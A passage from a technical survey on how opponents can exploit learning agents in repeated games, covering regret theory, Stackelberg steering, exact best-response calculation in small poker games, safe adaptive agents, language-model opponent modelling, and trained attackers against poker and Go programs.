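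The April paper, on FTRL dynamics, analyses how much of the regret a planner can collect from follow-the-regularised-leader learners. Such a learner chooses the mix y that maximises $\eta \langle S, y\rangle - h(y)$, where S lists what each action would have earned so far and h penalises putting too much probability on a few actions. Hedge is one example. The step size η is constant during a match of T rounds. As T grows, η goes to zero but ηT grows without limit, as happens when η is $1/\sqrt{T}$. The planner knows the payoffs and the learner's rule, and after each round the learner sees what every action would have earned.

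If the planner repeats one equilibrium strategy, its surplus is of order $N/\eta$, where N is the number of the learner's actions that are not best responses to that strategy. The surplus arises because the learner starts by spreading its probability over all its actions and drops the bad ones gradually. In rock-paper-scissors, N is zero and fixed play gains nothing, because every throw is a best response to the equal mix. If the learner can also forfeit a round and give away a point, N is 1. Hedge then forfeits a quarter of the time at first and stops only gradually.

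The planner can also alternate between two strategies that average out to an equilibrium strategy but favour different replies, so that the learner keeps shifting towards the reply that would have been right a round earlier. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove that, in most games with payoffs drawn uniformly at random between −1 and 1, this earns a surplus of at least $C\eta T$, where C depends on the game and the penalty. The step size must be small enough that the learner never comes close to abandoning either reply.

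The guaranteed surplus is tiny. When each player has ten actions, the theorem covers about 99% of games, but for Hedge it guarantees less than a ten-trillionth of a point per round. The theorem is useful because it shows that the surplus grows with the length of the match.

Some games can be much worse for the learner. The table shows the surplus the planner can expect over 1,000 rounds against Hedge by repeating the equal mix in the game with forfeits, and by repeating the cycle of scissors, paper, rock in the ordinary game.

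| Step size η | Equal mix, learner may forfeit | Cycle, ordinary game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 29 | 3 |
| 0.032 (about $1/\sqrt{1000}$) | 9 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 34 |

Raising the step size stops the forfeits sooner but also makes the learner easier to steer around the cycle. The bounds in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis, 2024) imply that, at the middle setting, no sequence of throws could win more than about 16 points from Hedge in the ordinary game. The deterministic bot would lose all 1,000 rounds to the same cycle. Randomising and reacting slowly therefore remove most, but not all, of the danger in this game.

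A planner can still earn a surplus against a learner whose scores contain random errors. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* considers such learners when their step size shrinks during the match. Under the paper's conditions, any fixed strategy chosen without regard to the match length $T$ earns at most a constant surplus. But if the learner keeps responding to small changes in its scores, alternating play can earn a surplus proportional to the sum of the step sizes, which grows like $\sqrt{T}$ for a common schedule. The planner can do this without seeing the errors.

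### Games that are not zero-sum

If the players' interests are not directly opposed, a planner can gain without the learner losing an equal amount, so the learner's regret no longer limits the planner's winnings. The usual benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most a player can earn by committing to a strategy when the other player best-responds to it.

*Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games* (DiGiovanni and Tewari, 2021) illustrates commitment with the game of Chicken. If both players yield, each gets 0.5. If only one yields, that player gets 0.25 and the other gets 1. If both insist, both get nothing. When a planner insists in every round, the learner gets 0.25 by yielding and 0 by insisting, so it learns to yield and the planner gets its Stackelberg value of 1.

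Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) prove in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that a planner can earn at least $(V-\varepsilon)T - o(T)$ over T rounds against any no-regret learner, for any ε above zero. Here V is the Stackelberg value, and o(T) is an amount that grows more slowly than T. The planner repeats its Stackelberg strategy, adjusted slightly so that the reply it wants is the learner's only best response. The proof assumes that, for each of the learner's actions, no mix of its other actions always does at least as well.

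Against some no-regret learners, the planner can do even better. Deng and colleagues consider mean-based learners, such as Hedge, which rarely play an action whose total payoff so far is well below the best action's. The game below is their example, with 0.1 replacing a payoff they make very small. Each cell gives the planner's payoff, then the learner's.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
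| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The planner wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right, but a learner who expects Bottom more than half the time prefers Mid. No commitment earns the planner more than 0, so the Stackelberg value is 0.

Suppose the planner plays Top for 500 rounds and Bottom for the next 500, and the learner always plays the action with the highest total. During the first half the learner plays Left, which reaches a total of 50 while Mid falls to −500 and Right stays at 0. Once the planner switches, Left loses its lead in about 50 rounds and the learner moves to Right. Mid is now the best reply, but its total takes the rest of the match to recover, so the learner stays on Right. The planner collects 2 a round for about 450 rounds, or roughly 900 points. Hedge would shift more gradually and give up less in a match of this length,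 but the planner's advantage would still grow in proportion to T.

The learner's regret in this match is practically zero, because the learner finishes with a total payoff of about 0 and no fixed action would have done better. Regret compares the learner only with fixed actions, so it doesn't detect the learner's mistake of playing Right in the rounds when Mid was better.

Swap regret, a stricter measure, does detect it. It compares the learner's score with what the learner would have scored under each rule of the form "whenever you played A, play B instead". Replacing Right with Mid would have earned the learner about 450 more points, so its swap regret is about 450. Deng and colleagues prove that a planner can earn no more than $VT + o(T)$ against a no-swap-regret learner, one whose swap regret grows more slowly than T. The same limit holds for any no-regret learner in a zero-sum game,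 or in any game where the learner has only two actions.

The proof groups the rounds by the learner's action. If swap regret is low, each action the learner plays often must be close to a best response to the planner's average play in the rounds where the learner plays it. The planner could have obtained much the same result by committing to that average play, so it earns at most about V in each group. As Hartline describes, a no-swap-regret learner in the game above keeps a separate record for the rounds in which it plays Right, so the 500 earlier rounds of Top don't count against Mid. Mid starts to look better soon after the learner moves to Right, so the planner's scheme fails.

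*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) proves the converse. If a learner has swap regret R on some sequence of payoffs, there is a game in which a planner earns R/2 more than T times the Stackelberg value. In this game, the learner's payoffs reproduce that sequence, and the planner receives half of what the learner would have gained by swapping. A learner that best-responded would gain nothing by swapping, so the Stackelberg value is at most zero. A learner with high swap regret can therefore be steered in some game, but that game may be nothing like the one a designer cares about. The paper also shows that if the learner has private information, even a separate no-swap-regret learner for each piece of information is not enough to prevent steering.

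The protection can also take a very long time to work. In an example of Hartline's, the learner chooses Left or Right while the planner plays Up. Left gives the planner 1 and the learner 0, while Right gives the planner 0 and the learner a small amount, say 0.01. If the planner plays Down, both get 0. The Stackelberg value is 0, because a best-responding learner always answers Up with Right. But Hedge shifts toward Right slowly, because Right pays it only slightly more than Left. With a step size of $1/\sqrt{1000}$, it still plays Left 42% of the time after 1,000 rounds of Up. By then the planner has earned about 461 points, and the learner's regret is less than 5 points. The planner's average would fall to 0.1 a round only in a match of about 480,000 rounds, even though Hedge is a no-swap-regret learner when it has two actions.

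Holding a planner to its Stackelberg value may not help the learner much either. In Chicken, a no-swap-regret learner still gets a payoff of 0.25 against a planner who never yields. DiGiovanni and Tewari designed an algorithm that tries several ways of playing and switches to a strategy that enforces a fair split if it finds evidence that it is being exploited. They prove that an opponent does not benefit from exploiting it. This result requires both players to know the payoffs, and the algorithm's performance guarantees cover only three defined classes of opponent.

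### Finding the best plan

The plans above are simple, but finding the best one can be intractable. Assos and colleagues studied a learner that always plays the action with the best record. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can take any chosen percentage and find a plan within that percentage of the best in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the game, the length of the match and the precision required. The result is narrow because the proof relies on the difficulty of distinguishing a best total of T from one of T − 1, and because the learner is not a no-regret one.

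Later papers removed both restrictions. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman, 2025) proved that planning against Hedge is hard even if the planner accepts losing a small constant amount per round. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extended this to a broad class of mean-based learners and to planners that can randomise. These are worst-case results about specially built games, so a particular game may still be easy to plan for.

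*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* gives an easy method for zero-sum games. Each round, the planner plays the best response to the learner's current mixed strategy, which brings its total payoff within the learner's regret bound of what the best possible plan would earn. This guarantee is weak for a tester because repeating an equilibrium strategy also meets it, and in ordinary rock-paper-scissors that strategy wins nothing on average.

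To measure how much a learning agent can lose, a tester needs an opponent that plans over the whole match. In the game with Left, Mid and Right, a frozen copy taken after 500 rounds would always play Left, and no opponent can earn more than 0 from it, even though the live learner is about to give up 900 points. An attacker that looks only one round ahead would also miss these points, because Top and Bottom both earn 0 against Left and it has no reason to prefer Top. If a search for a good plan fails in a game that is not zero-sum, the search may have been too weak. Low regret doesn't rule out a good plan either, since the learner's regret was practically zero in the game with Left, Mid and Right.

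### When the attacker does not know the rule

Real opponents rarely know the update rule. Worst-case testing is still valid, because the tester usually has the program's code. Opponents' lack of knowledge does matter for predicting ordinary play, but less than it might seem.

*Winning Without Observing Payoffs* (Blum and Dutz, 2024) studies an attacker who knows the rule the opponent follows but not which actions beat which. The attacker sees the opponent's moves but never learns who won a round. The games are symmetric, with only wins, losses and ties, and every action beats at least one other and loses to at least one other. Against an opponent that always plays to beat the attacker's last move, the attacker tries each action once and sees which move the opponent plays to beat it. In a game with three actions, the attacker wins every round after the fourth.

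The attacker can also beat an opponent that, much like the bot at the start of this section, plays whatever would have done best against the attacker's whole record. The attacker plays one action once, the next three times, the next nine times and so on, so that each action in turn dominates the record and the opponent responds with a move that beats it. After that, the attacker wins nearly every round, but the number of rounds this preparation may take grows exponentially with the number of actions.

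The attacker doesn't need to know exactly which rule its opponent uses. In Blum and Dutz's method, the attacker keeps a list of candidate rules, predicts the opponent's next move by majority vote, and crosses off every candidate that was wrong. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half the remaining list. In a game whose payoffs the attacker already knows, such as rock-paper-scissors, a list of a million deterministic rules would lead to at most 19 wrong predictions, provided the true rule is on it. Keeping a deterministic rule secret therefore offers little protection if an attacker can guess the general kind of rule.

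An attacker who does not know the game cannot always guarantee a profit. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the attacker cannot tell an opponent that plays the best reply to the last move from one that plays the worst reply in a version with wins and losses reversed. Blum and Dutz leave randomised opponents for future work, and note that against a regret-minimising opponent in these games, the attacker may be unable to do better than the game value in the long run.

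An attacker can sometimes steer a randomised learner knowing only which family of algorithms it belongs to. Deng and colleagues' plan of Top followed by Bottom works against any mean-based learner, and the alternating plan for zero-sum games works whichever penalty the learner uses. But both plans require the attacker to know the payoffs. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) shows that when the learner's payoffs are unknown, finding the Stackelberg strategy by playing against a mean-based learner takes, in some games, a number of rounds exponential in the number of actions. Against a no-swap-regret learner, it takes only polynomially many. An attacker who does not know the payoffs may therefore reach the Stackelberg value more easily against a no-swap-regret learner, even though exceeding that value is harder.

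## Experiments in small games where the right answer can be computed

The proofs so far mostly give bounds on what an opponent could win. In a small game, a computer can find the exact amount if the tester has the program's full strategy and the strategy stays fixed.

### Working backwards through the game tree

A game tree contains every possible sequence of deals and actions. A computer finds the best response to a fixed strategy by starting at the ends of the tree and working back to the beginning. At each of the responder's decisions, it picks the action with the highest average payoff, given the choices it has already made further down the tree.

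When cards are hidden, the responder has to act the same way in all positions that look the same to it. Game theorists call a set of such positions an information set. The computer picks one action for the whole set, weighting each position by the probability that the deal and the fixed strategy led there.

Kuhn poker is small enough to work through by hand. Two players each put one chip in the pot and receive one card from a deck of a jack, a queen and a king. The first player can pass or bet one chip. If the first player bets, the second folds or calls. If the first player passes, the second can also pass, in which case the higher card wins, or bet, in which case the first player folds or calls.

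*AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) uses a test opponent called Maniac. In the second seat, Maniac bets with a jack or a king after a pass, and passes with a queen. After a bet, it folds a jack and calls with anything else.

Suppose the first player holds the queen, has passed and now faces a bet. Maniac is equally likely to hold the jack or the king, so calling wins 2 or loses 2 and breaks even on average. Folding loses 1, so calling is the best response. Against an opponent who bet only with the king, calling would always lose 2, so folding would be better.

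When the first player holds a queen, an opening pass is worth 0, as just calculated. An opening bet wins 1 when Maniac folds a jack and loses 2 when it calls with a king, for an average of −0.5. The same calculation for the other two cards gives the following averages.

| First player's card | Pass, then make the best reply | Bet |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | −1 | −2 |
| Queen | 0 | −0.5 |
| King | 1.5 | 1.5 |

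The best response therefore earns (−1 + 0 + 1.5)/3, or 1/6 of a chip a hand. The game value for the first player is −1/18, so Maniac's exploitability in the second seat is 1/6 + 1/18, or about 0.22 chips a hand.

Finding a best response to an opponent whose strategy is fixed everywhere takes little computation because it needs only one pass through the game tree, as *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) points out. Solving for an equilibrium takes many passes. An opponent that adapts between hands is much harder to handle because the tree must cover the whole match. One hand of Kuhn poker has 30 possible histories (six deals times five betting sequences), so ten hands have about 6 × 10¹⁴. Even in this tiny game, computing an exact best response to the opponent's update rule is infeasible unless a few numbers capture everything the opponent remembers.

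The right answer can be computed in much larger games when strategies are fixed. Leduc hold'em has 288 information sets ignoring suits and 936 counting them, and computing a best response takes a few thousandths of a second. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) handles games with 6 to 27 million information sets in roughly 30 to 90 seconds. Visiting the whole game tree is infeasible in still larger games such as full-size poker, but *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) describes a method that can often avoid this. No-limit hold'em is so large that researchers could only estimate its size until *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* (2013) gave a way to count its situations without visiting them all.

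### Exact scores for fixed strategies

Rudolph and colleagues wrote their fast calculation to settle a dispute about training methods. The simplest way to train a game program is to let it play itself and make actions more likely when they score better than expected. Many researchers thought these policy-gradient methods were unsuitable for games with hidden information, because two copies of a program can cycle through strategies, such as from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. They had therefore built more elaborate methods on algorithms that provably approach equilibrium.

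The evidence behind this view was weak. Most papers reported either exploitability in very small games such as Leduc or the results of matches between programs in larger games. In Leduc, a program meets the same few situations repeatedly and can learn each one precisely, but in a large game it has to play well in situations it has never seen. Match results depend on which opponents are chosen.

The new test used five games. One was the bluffing game Liar's Dice, with two five-sided dice for each player. The other four were versions of tic-tac-toe and the connection game Hex, played on a board of nine cells, in which players cannot see each other's pieces. Rudolph and colleagues tried 50 random settings of each of seven training methods in each game, with three runs per setting, then ran the best five settings ten more times each. The 7,000 training runs took more than 345,000 hours of processor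 time.

None of the four more elaborate methods outperformed the three policy-gradient methods. Two of the four came close in some games, and the other two were mostly far behind. Matches between the trained programs gave similar results.

Because Rudolph and colleagues expected this result and did the tuning themselves, they published every run. They also caution that four of the five games are alike, that the test covered only one version of each elaborate method, and that all the methods seemed to be still improving when training stopped at 10 million steps. Exact measurement was enough to show that the field had dismissed policy-gradient methods without good evidence, but the experiment doesn't prove that these methods are better in general.

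Each of the 7,000 scores measures the strategy a program had at the end of training. The programs learned by playing, but none would adjust to the opponent in a later match.

### An agent that computes its exploitability before each change

Li and Huang apply exact calculation to an agent that does adjust. Their agent starts a match with an approximate equilibrium strategy and may revise it at six points over 800 hands. The strategy is fixed between those points, so the agent can calculate exactly how exploitable it is.

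First, the agent looks for departures from equilibrium play. Leduc has too many situations to track separately, so the agent sorts the opponent's actions into 12 groups by betting round, hand strength and whether the opponent faces a raise. When it does not see the opponent's card, it divides the observation among the cards the opponent could hold. The groups give 30 frequencies to monitor, such as how often the opponent raises with a pair.

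Checking 30 frequencies repeatedly would produce many false alarms with ordinary confidence intervals, so the agent uses wider intervals that remain valid however often it checks them. The chance of any false alarm during the whole match is at most 5% if the opponent's strategy is fixed and some simplifying assumptions hold. The agent acts on a frequency only if its whole interval lies more than 10 percentage points from the equilibrium frequency.

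The agent then builds a cautious opponent model, using the end of the interval nearest to equilibrium. Suppose an equilibrium player would raise 30% of the time in some group of situations, and the opponent has raised in 70% of 155 observations. Li and Huang's formula gives an interval of about 52% to 88%, so the agent assumes that the opponent raises 52% of the time. With only 40 observations, the interval would start at about 35%, and the agent would keep assuming equilibrium play.

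Next, the agent computes a restricted Nash response (the compromise between equilibrium and best response described earlier) to this model. It can choose among seven levels of trust in the model, from 0 to 0.9, and can try at most two higher levels each time it reconsiders.

Finally, the agent computes a best response to the complete candidate strategy and discards the candidate if an opponent could win more than 0.15 chips a hand above the game value. In Leduc, solving for a candidate takes about 6.6 seconds and checking it takes 0.003 seconds.

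The check doesn't use the opponent model, so a wrong model can reduce the agent's profit but can't raise its expected loss above the limit. An opponent may still influence which strategy the agent uses next, but the agent only uses strategies that have passed the check. Over 800 hands, the limit allows an expected loss of up to 120 chips.

Li and Huang tested the agent in Leduc against 24 scripted opponents, with ten matches against each. Twelve of the opponents played at equilibrium except for one or two blunders, such as folding the best possible hand. The other twelve deviated slightly from equilibrium at almost every decision. The gains below are exact averages over the last fifth of each match, in chips per hand.

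| Method | Average gain | Highest exploitability of any strategy played |
|---|---|---|
| Best response, with the opponent's strategy known | 1.169 | 6.11 |
| Best response to the model in half of hands, otherwise equilibrium | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Li and Huang's agent | 0.209 | 0.150 |
| Restricted response with trust fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| All-or-nothing rule | 0.034 | Not computed |

The all-or-nothing rule plays the equilibrium strategy, but in a tenth of hands it tries exploiting a suspected weakness. It switches to a full best response once its winnings confirm that this exploitation is profitable. Li and Huang's agent gained 6.2 times as much as the rule, but this comparison overstates the agent's advantage because the rule often never reached a decision. It kept losing money on these trials, so it lost money overall against three opponents.

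Simple mixing used the same model as the other method and gained about as much, but it was almost 14 times as exploitable. The model is close to equilibrium, where several actions are nearly tied. A best response to the model always picks the slightly better action, which makes it easy to beat, and the mixture plays that best response half the time.

The row with trust fixed at 0.5 shows that most of the gain comes from the restricted response itself, since adjusting trust added only 0.016 chips a hand. Exploitability also stayed under 0.15 with trust fixed at 0.5, though nothing in the method ensured this. In a separate test on six of the opponents, fixing trust at 0.7 raised exploitability to 0.248.

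Li and Huang then tested the agent against three kinds of adaptive opponent. The first computed a new best response whenever the agent changed strategy. The second played badly until the agent adjusted and then punished it, which is the get-taught-and-exploited problem. The third played the equilibrium strategy for 400 hands and then deviated. Against the second opponent, the agent lost 0.009 chips a hand, or about 7 chips over 800 hands. A version without the limit lost 1.25 chips a hand, or about 1,000 in total.

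This audit covered Leduc, Leduc with five ranks of card, and a small version of Liar's Dice. None of its 36,000 hands had an expected loss above the computed exploitability by more than the allowed error of 0.005 chips. These hands amount to far fewer independent tests, because they come from 45 matches and the agent can use at most seven strategies in a match. The limit follows from a proof, so a violation would have meant a programming error or an inaccurate calculation. The audit is therefore good evidence that the code does what the proof requires.

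### Too little evidence to act on

The agent's main weakness is that it often does nothing. Its average gain was about 18% of what a best response would have won, and it profited from only 13 of the 24 opponents.

A match of 800 hands gives between 40 and 155 observations for each group of situations. The interval extends about 35 percentage points on either side of the observed frequency with 40 observations, and about 18 with 155. With the 10-point margin added, the agent reacts only when the opponent's observed frequency is at least 28 to 45 points from equilibrium, depending on the group. Many of the opponents that deviated slightly everywhere never came close to that threshold, even though a best response would have won between 0.20 and 1.84 chips a hand from them.

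Longer matches help the agent. With intervals better suited to long matches, it acted against 1 of these 12 opponents after 800 hands, 5 after 2,400 and 7 after 5,000. In five-rank Leduc, which has 780 information sets, it acted against 0, 1 and 4 of the 12. Even with 5,000 hands, the agent won an average of 0.007 chips a hand in that game, while a best response would have won 0.38.

A large mistake can also stay hidden if it occurs in a rare situation. Li and Huang built three opponents for five-rank Leduc that would lose at least 1.30 chips a hand to a best response. The agent won nothing from them because it did not observe their mistakes often enough in 800 hands. Li and Huang chose these opponents partly because the mistakes were hard to observe, so we can't infer from this result how common such cases are.

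Scripted opponents may also be easier to exploit than programs whose flaws nobody designed. Li and Huang used 12 such programs, all partly trained, as opponents in Liar's Dice. The agent profited from 11 of them, but its average gain was only 0.0065 chips a hand.

### Two adaptive programs without the exploitability check

StratFormer and AlphaExploitem also adapt in Leduc, but both are neural networks that learned to adapt during training. StratFormer receives running totals of the opponent's actions, while AlphaExploitem receives a record of every earlier hand in the match.

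StratFormer did better than equilibrium play against 8 of 12 opponents, and 6 of those gains were statistically clear, but most of its extra profit came from one wild raiser. More worryingly, it lost 0.165 big blinds a hand to a milder opponent that called slightly too often. Equilibrium play won about 0.006 a hand from that opponent, and a best response would have won 0.23. Caen and colleagues suggest that StratFormer bluffed too much against a player who rarely folds.

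Unlike Caen and colleagues, Murgoci and colleagues measured how much of the profit came from remembering the opponent. They blanked out the record of earlier hands and let the same network play again. In Leduc, its winnings fell from 1.10 to 0.54 big blinds a hand against the eight weak players it had trained with, and from 1.16 to 0.52 against twelve it had never played. The network therefore made about half its profit without any memory of the opponent, by using a general style that does well against weak players.

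Murgoci and colleagues treat the difference as a minimum for what memory contributes. But it could overstate memory's contribution, because blanking an input that a network relies on may damage its play in other ways. That damage was probably modest, since a program trained without hand histories or weak opponents won about 0.5.

Neither Murgoci and colleagues nor Caen and colleagues report how exploitable their program is while it adapts. Both teams tested safety only by playing matches against an equilibrium player, and AlphaExploitem lost slightly in its Leduc poker matches.

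| | Li and Huang | Caen and colleagues | Murgoci and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed opponents in Leduc | 24 | 12 | 20 |
| How they measured winnings | Exact calculation | Sampled hands | Sampled hands |
| Separate measure of what memory adds | No | No | Yes |
| Exploitability of the strategies played | Yes | No | No |
| Test opponents that react to the agent | Three kinds | None | None |

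One of AlphaExploitem's test opponents in Kuhn poker changes its play, but only by alternating between two styles every 50 hands. A program that exploits such opponents well might still be easy to bait. Leduc poker is small enough to check this, at least for the strategy a network would play at a given point in a match, so the method allowed the check and it was left out by choice.

### Winning, predicting and tracking what the opponent expects

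In the hide-and-seek experiments mentioned earlier, Xie and colleagues could measure how much a language model won separately from how well it understood its opponent, because the opponent was simulated and they could read its internal numbers.

Both players choose one of two actions at the same time. The seeker wins a point if the choices match, and the hider wins a point if they differ. In each round, the simulated opponent calculates how likely the model is to choose each action, then sets the probabilities of its own actions accordingly. The simplest opponent only tracks how often the model has chosen each action. More complex ones also assume the model is learning to predict them.

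This allows three separate scores: the points won, the error in the model's forecast of the opponent's next action compared with the true probability, and the error in the model's estimate of what the opponent expects the model to do. Xie and colleagues use mean squared error for both errors and compare it with the error from always answering 50%.

A player can score poorly on forecasting and still win, because the game has only two actions and a forecast only needs to fall on the correct side of one half to lead to the right move. For example, if the opponent will choose the first action with probability 0.9, a forecast of 0.51 leads to the same move as a forecast of 0.9.

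Training on examples of good moves improved the play of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Against one of the more complex opponents, its result per 50-round match rose from −13.5 to +2.3 points as seeker and from −14.4 to −1.2 as hider. Some of that skill was specific to the opponents in training. Against GPT-5.4, the trained model won 1.9 points per match as seeker but lost 14.7 as hider.

Xie and colleagues then trained the small model directly on the opponent's true probabilities. In 60 new matches, its forecast error fell from 0.081 to 0.010, below the 0.059 from always answering 50%. But the prompts had told the model which type of opponent it faced and with what settings. On another set of matches, removing this description raised the error from 0.012 to 0.052. The model had learned to apply a description of the opponent more than to work one out from play. When half the training examples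 left out the description, the error on prompts without it fell to 0.034, compared with 0.049 after the same amount of training with the description always included. The improvement was uneven, and forecasts of the simplest opponent got worse.

Tests of GPT-5.4, a larger model that OpenAI has since superseded, support the same conclusion. When Xie and colleagues gave it the opponent's exact update rule, 52 of its 54 forecasts were within 0.001 of the true probability, so it could do the arithmetic. Without the rule, its estimates of what the opponent expected had an error of 0.027, about twice the error of always answering 50% (0.013).

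They also replaced the model's estimate of what its opponent expected with the correct one. The model's forecast error fell from 0.043 to 0.015, and it chose the better action in 52 of 54 decisions instead of 36. This test covers only six matches, and the correct estimate nearly determines the best action. If a seeker expects the model to hide on the left, the seeker will probably look there, so the model should hide on the right. Still, the comparison shows that GPT-5.4 could use a correct estimate but often failed to form one from the history of play.

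### From an estimate to an action

Some models also fail to turn their estimate of an opponent into a good move. Xie and colleagues asked an untrained Qwen2.5-7B to write down the opponent's likely next action and then its own best reply. When the model played as hider, its reply fitted its prediction in 959 of 1,000 decisions. When it played as seeker, its reply did so in only 394, which is worse than choosing at random.

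*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) studies this step in three open models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The models played repeated games with two actions against an opponent that chose each action with a fixed probability. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple statistical tool, to estimate that probability from the model's internal activity just before it moved. They compared the model's payoff with the payoff from a best response to the probe's estimate.

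The best response to the estimate scored higher than the models' actual play in about 95% of games. Llama's own play closed only 34% of the gap between random and perfect play, while a best response to the estimate closed nearly all of it. Best responses to the estimates the models stated in words also scored higher than their actual play.

These results are good evidence that the models played badly although they had enough information to play well. They are weaker evidence about opponent modelling. Sobotka and colleagues drew the payoffs at random, and in about half of such games one action is better whatever the opponent does. The sample prompt in their paper describes one of these games. A model that chooses wrongly in such a game has misread or ignored the payoffs, and a better estimate of the opponent would not help it.

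Another part of the problem was that the models favoured the letter A, which had no strategic meaning. They often gave the best action a probability above 0.9 when it was labelled A, but much less when it was labelled B. Swapping the labels showed that the preference followed the letter, not the action's position in the list.

When the probe estimates a fixed probability, it may be doing some of the counting itself. Estimating a fixed probability is close to counting past actions, and a similar tool trained only on the visible history did nearly as well. For harder quantities, such as the equilibrium of the game, the tool trained on the history performed near chance while the probe did much better, so the model must have done some of the computation.

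The prompts asked for a single letter with no explanation, which left little room to reason. Newer models may do better. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap between estimate and action largely disappeared in games with two actions, but it returned in games with three.

### What changes in larger games

A failure in a small game is usually informative. If a program loses to an opponent who calls slightly too often in six-card poker, its designers cannot blame the size of the game, and they can measure exactly how far it fell short of the best possible play. Success is harder to carry over to larger games, and not only because they take more computing time.

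In Leduc poker, Li and Huang's agent spends about 2,000 times as long solving for a candidate as checking it. If that ratio held in a game where the check takes a minute, as in Rudolph and colleagues' games, each candidate would take about a day and a half. Faster solving methods would help, but agents for full-size poker would probably have to replace the exact check with an approximate one. An approximate search for a best response may miss the most damaging opponent, so it would not support the same guarantee.

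The shortage of evidence may be a bigger obstacle. A larger game spreads the same number of hands over more situations, and Li and Huang's agent already had too few observations in a game with 780 information sets. Grouping similar situations gives more data for each estimate but hides differences within a group. An agent for a large game has to guess which situations are alike, and a poor guess does less harm in a small game.

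The choice of opponents also limits what these experiments can show. Li and Huang made many of their flawed players by shifting the action probabilities of an equilibrium strategy, as did Caen and colleagues. People and independently built programs may have other kinds of flaws and may change their play when they start losing.

In some settings, computing an exact answer is impractical. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash bargain over a price 20 times in a row, with access to the earlier negotiations. Across 49 pairings of instructions, such as "cunning" against "fairness valuing", the model's average result usually changed little between the first five rounds and the last five. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models often fail to adapt. But steady results could also mean that both sides adapted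 and the effects cancelled out. A tester could check this in Leduc by computing how much a best response would have won in each round, but not in a negotiation, where a move can be any message in ordinary language and nobody can search all of them for the best reply.

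## Attackers trained against strong game programs

Go (roughly 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions) and no-limit hold'em are far too large for the exact best-response calculation that works in Leduc. Researchers instead look for an opponent that beats the program, either by writing a search rule or by training an attacker. The attacker's average winnings above the game value are a lower bound on exploitability, because a best response would win at least as much. A failed attack doesn't show that the program is hard to beat, because the attacker may be weak.

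### Local best response in poker

*Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced local best response, a search rule that plays ordinary hands against the program under test but can also look up how the program would act with any cards. It starts by treating all the private hands the program could hold as equally likely, then updates their probabilities after each action. If the program would always raise with a strong hand but only a tenth of the time with a weak one, a raise makes each strong hand ten times as likely as each weak one.

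The rule then chooses the action with the best average result, assuming that nobody bets again afterwards. Suppose the pot holds 10 chips and the rule has a 40% chance of winning if both players check. Checking is worth 4 chips. If a bet of 10 would make the program fold half the time, and the rule would win 30% of the remaining hands, betting is worth

$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times (0.3 \times 20 - 0.7 \times 10) = 4.5$$

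so the rule bets.

Lisý and Bowling tested four programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition, including the second- and third-placed entries from 2016. The top three that year had finished within 0.024 big blinds a hand of one another. Local best response won more than 3.18 big blinds a hand from every program tested, while a player who folds every hand loses 0.75.

These results depended heavily on the attacker's settings. When local best response could choose from 56 bet sizes throughout the hand, it won 0.57 big blinds a hand from a 2014 program called Hyperborean. When it had to check or call in the first two betting rounds, it won 4.68. The restriction helped because local best response looks only one action ahead, which had led it to bet too early.

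An attack can fail even when a program has a large weakness, as happened with another program in the study. This program distinguished every possible hand, but it had planned only for pot-sized and all-in bets. When local best response used only those bets, it lost 0.54 big blinds a hand, although an exact best response with the same restriction would have won 0.09. When local best response could use all 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, it won 2.40 big blinds a hand.

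### Learning the best response

Local best response relies on a rule of thumb specific to poker. Timbers and colleagues replaced that rule with a neural network and a tree search. The attacker trains by playing against a frozen copy of the program, and its search uses the program's strategy to predict the program's replies. The method works in almost any two-player zero-sum game.

In Leduc, where exploitability can be calculated exactly, neural-network attackers found 86% of the exploitability of a player that acts at random and 93% of that of a poorly trained program. An attack took 150 seconds and the exact calculation took 30 millionths of a second, so Timbers and colleagues recommend the attack only for games where the exact calculation is infeasible.

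They also compared the two kinds of attacker on simple strategies in a large poker game. The figures are in big blinds a game.

| Strategy under attack | Exact best response | Local best response | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always call | 2.33 | 2.31 | 1.61 |
| Act at random | 8.80 | 5.69 | 8.71 |

Local best response assumes that the opponent will call until the end, which is exactly right for the first strategy. The learned attacker does much better against the second, where planning several actions ahead helps. Since both results are lower bounds, a tester can run both attackers and keep the higher figure.

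In chess, the learned attacker beat a self-taught program that had trained for 50,000 steps but failed against versions trained for 100,000 steps or more. These later versions were still weak. Their network alone could not beat the chess engine Stockfish at its lowest setting, and with search the program could not beat Stockfish above level 5. Timbers and colleagues think the attack failed because the attacker started from random play and had no wins to learn from.

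In Go, the attacker found a winning method at every search setting tested, although it needed more training when the program searched longer. But the method exploited a scoring convention. Human players remove stones that are certain to be captured before they count the score, whereas most computer versions of Go leave them on the board. The attacker got the program to end games that the program lost under computer scoring but would have won under human scoring.

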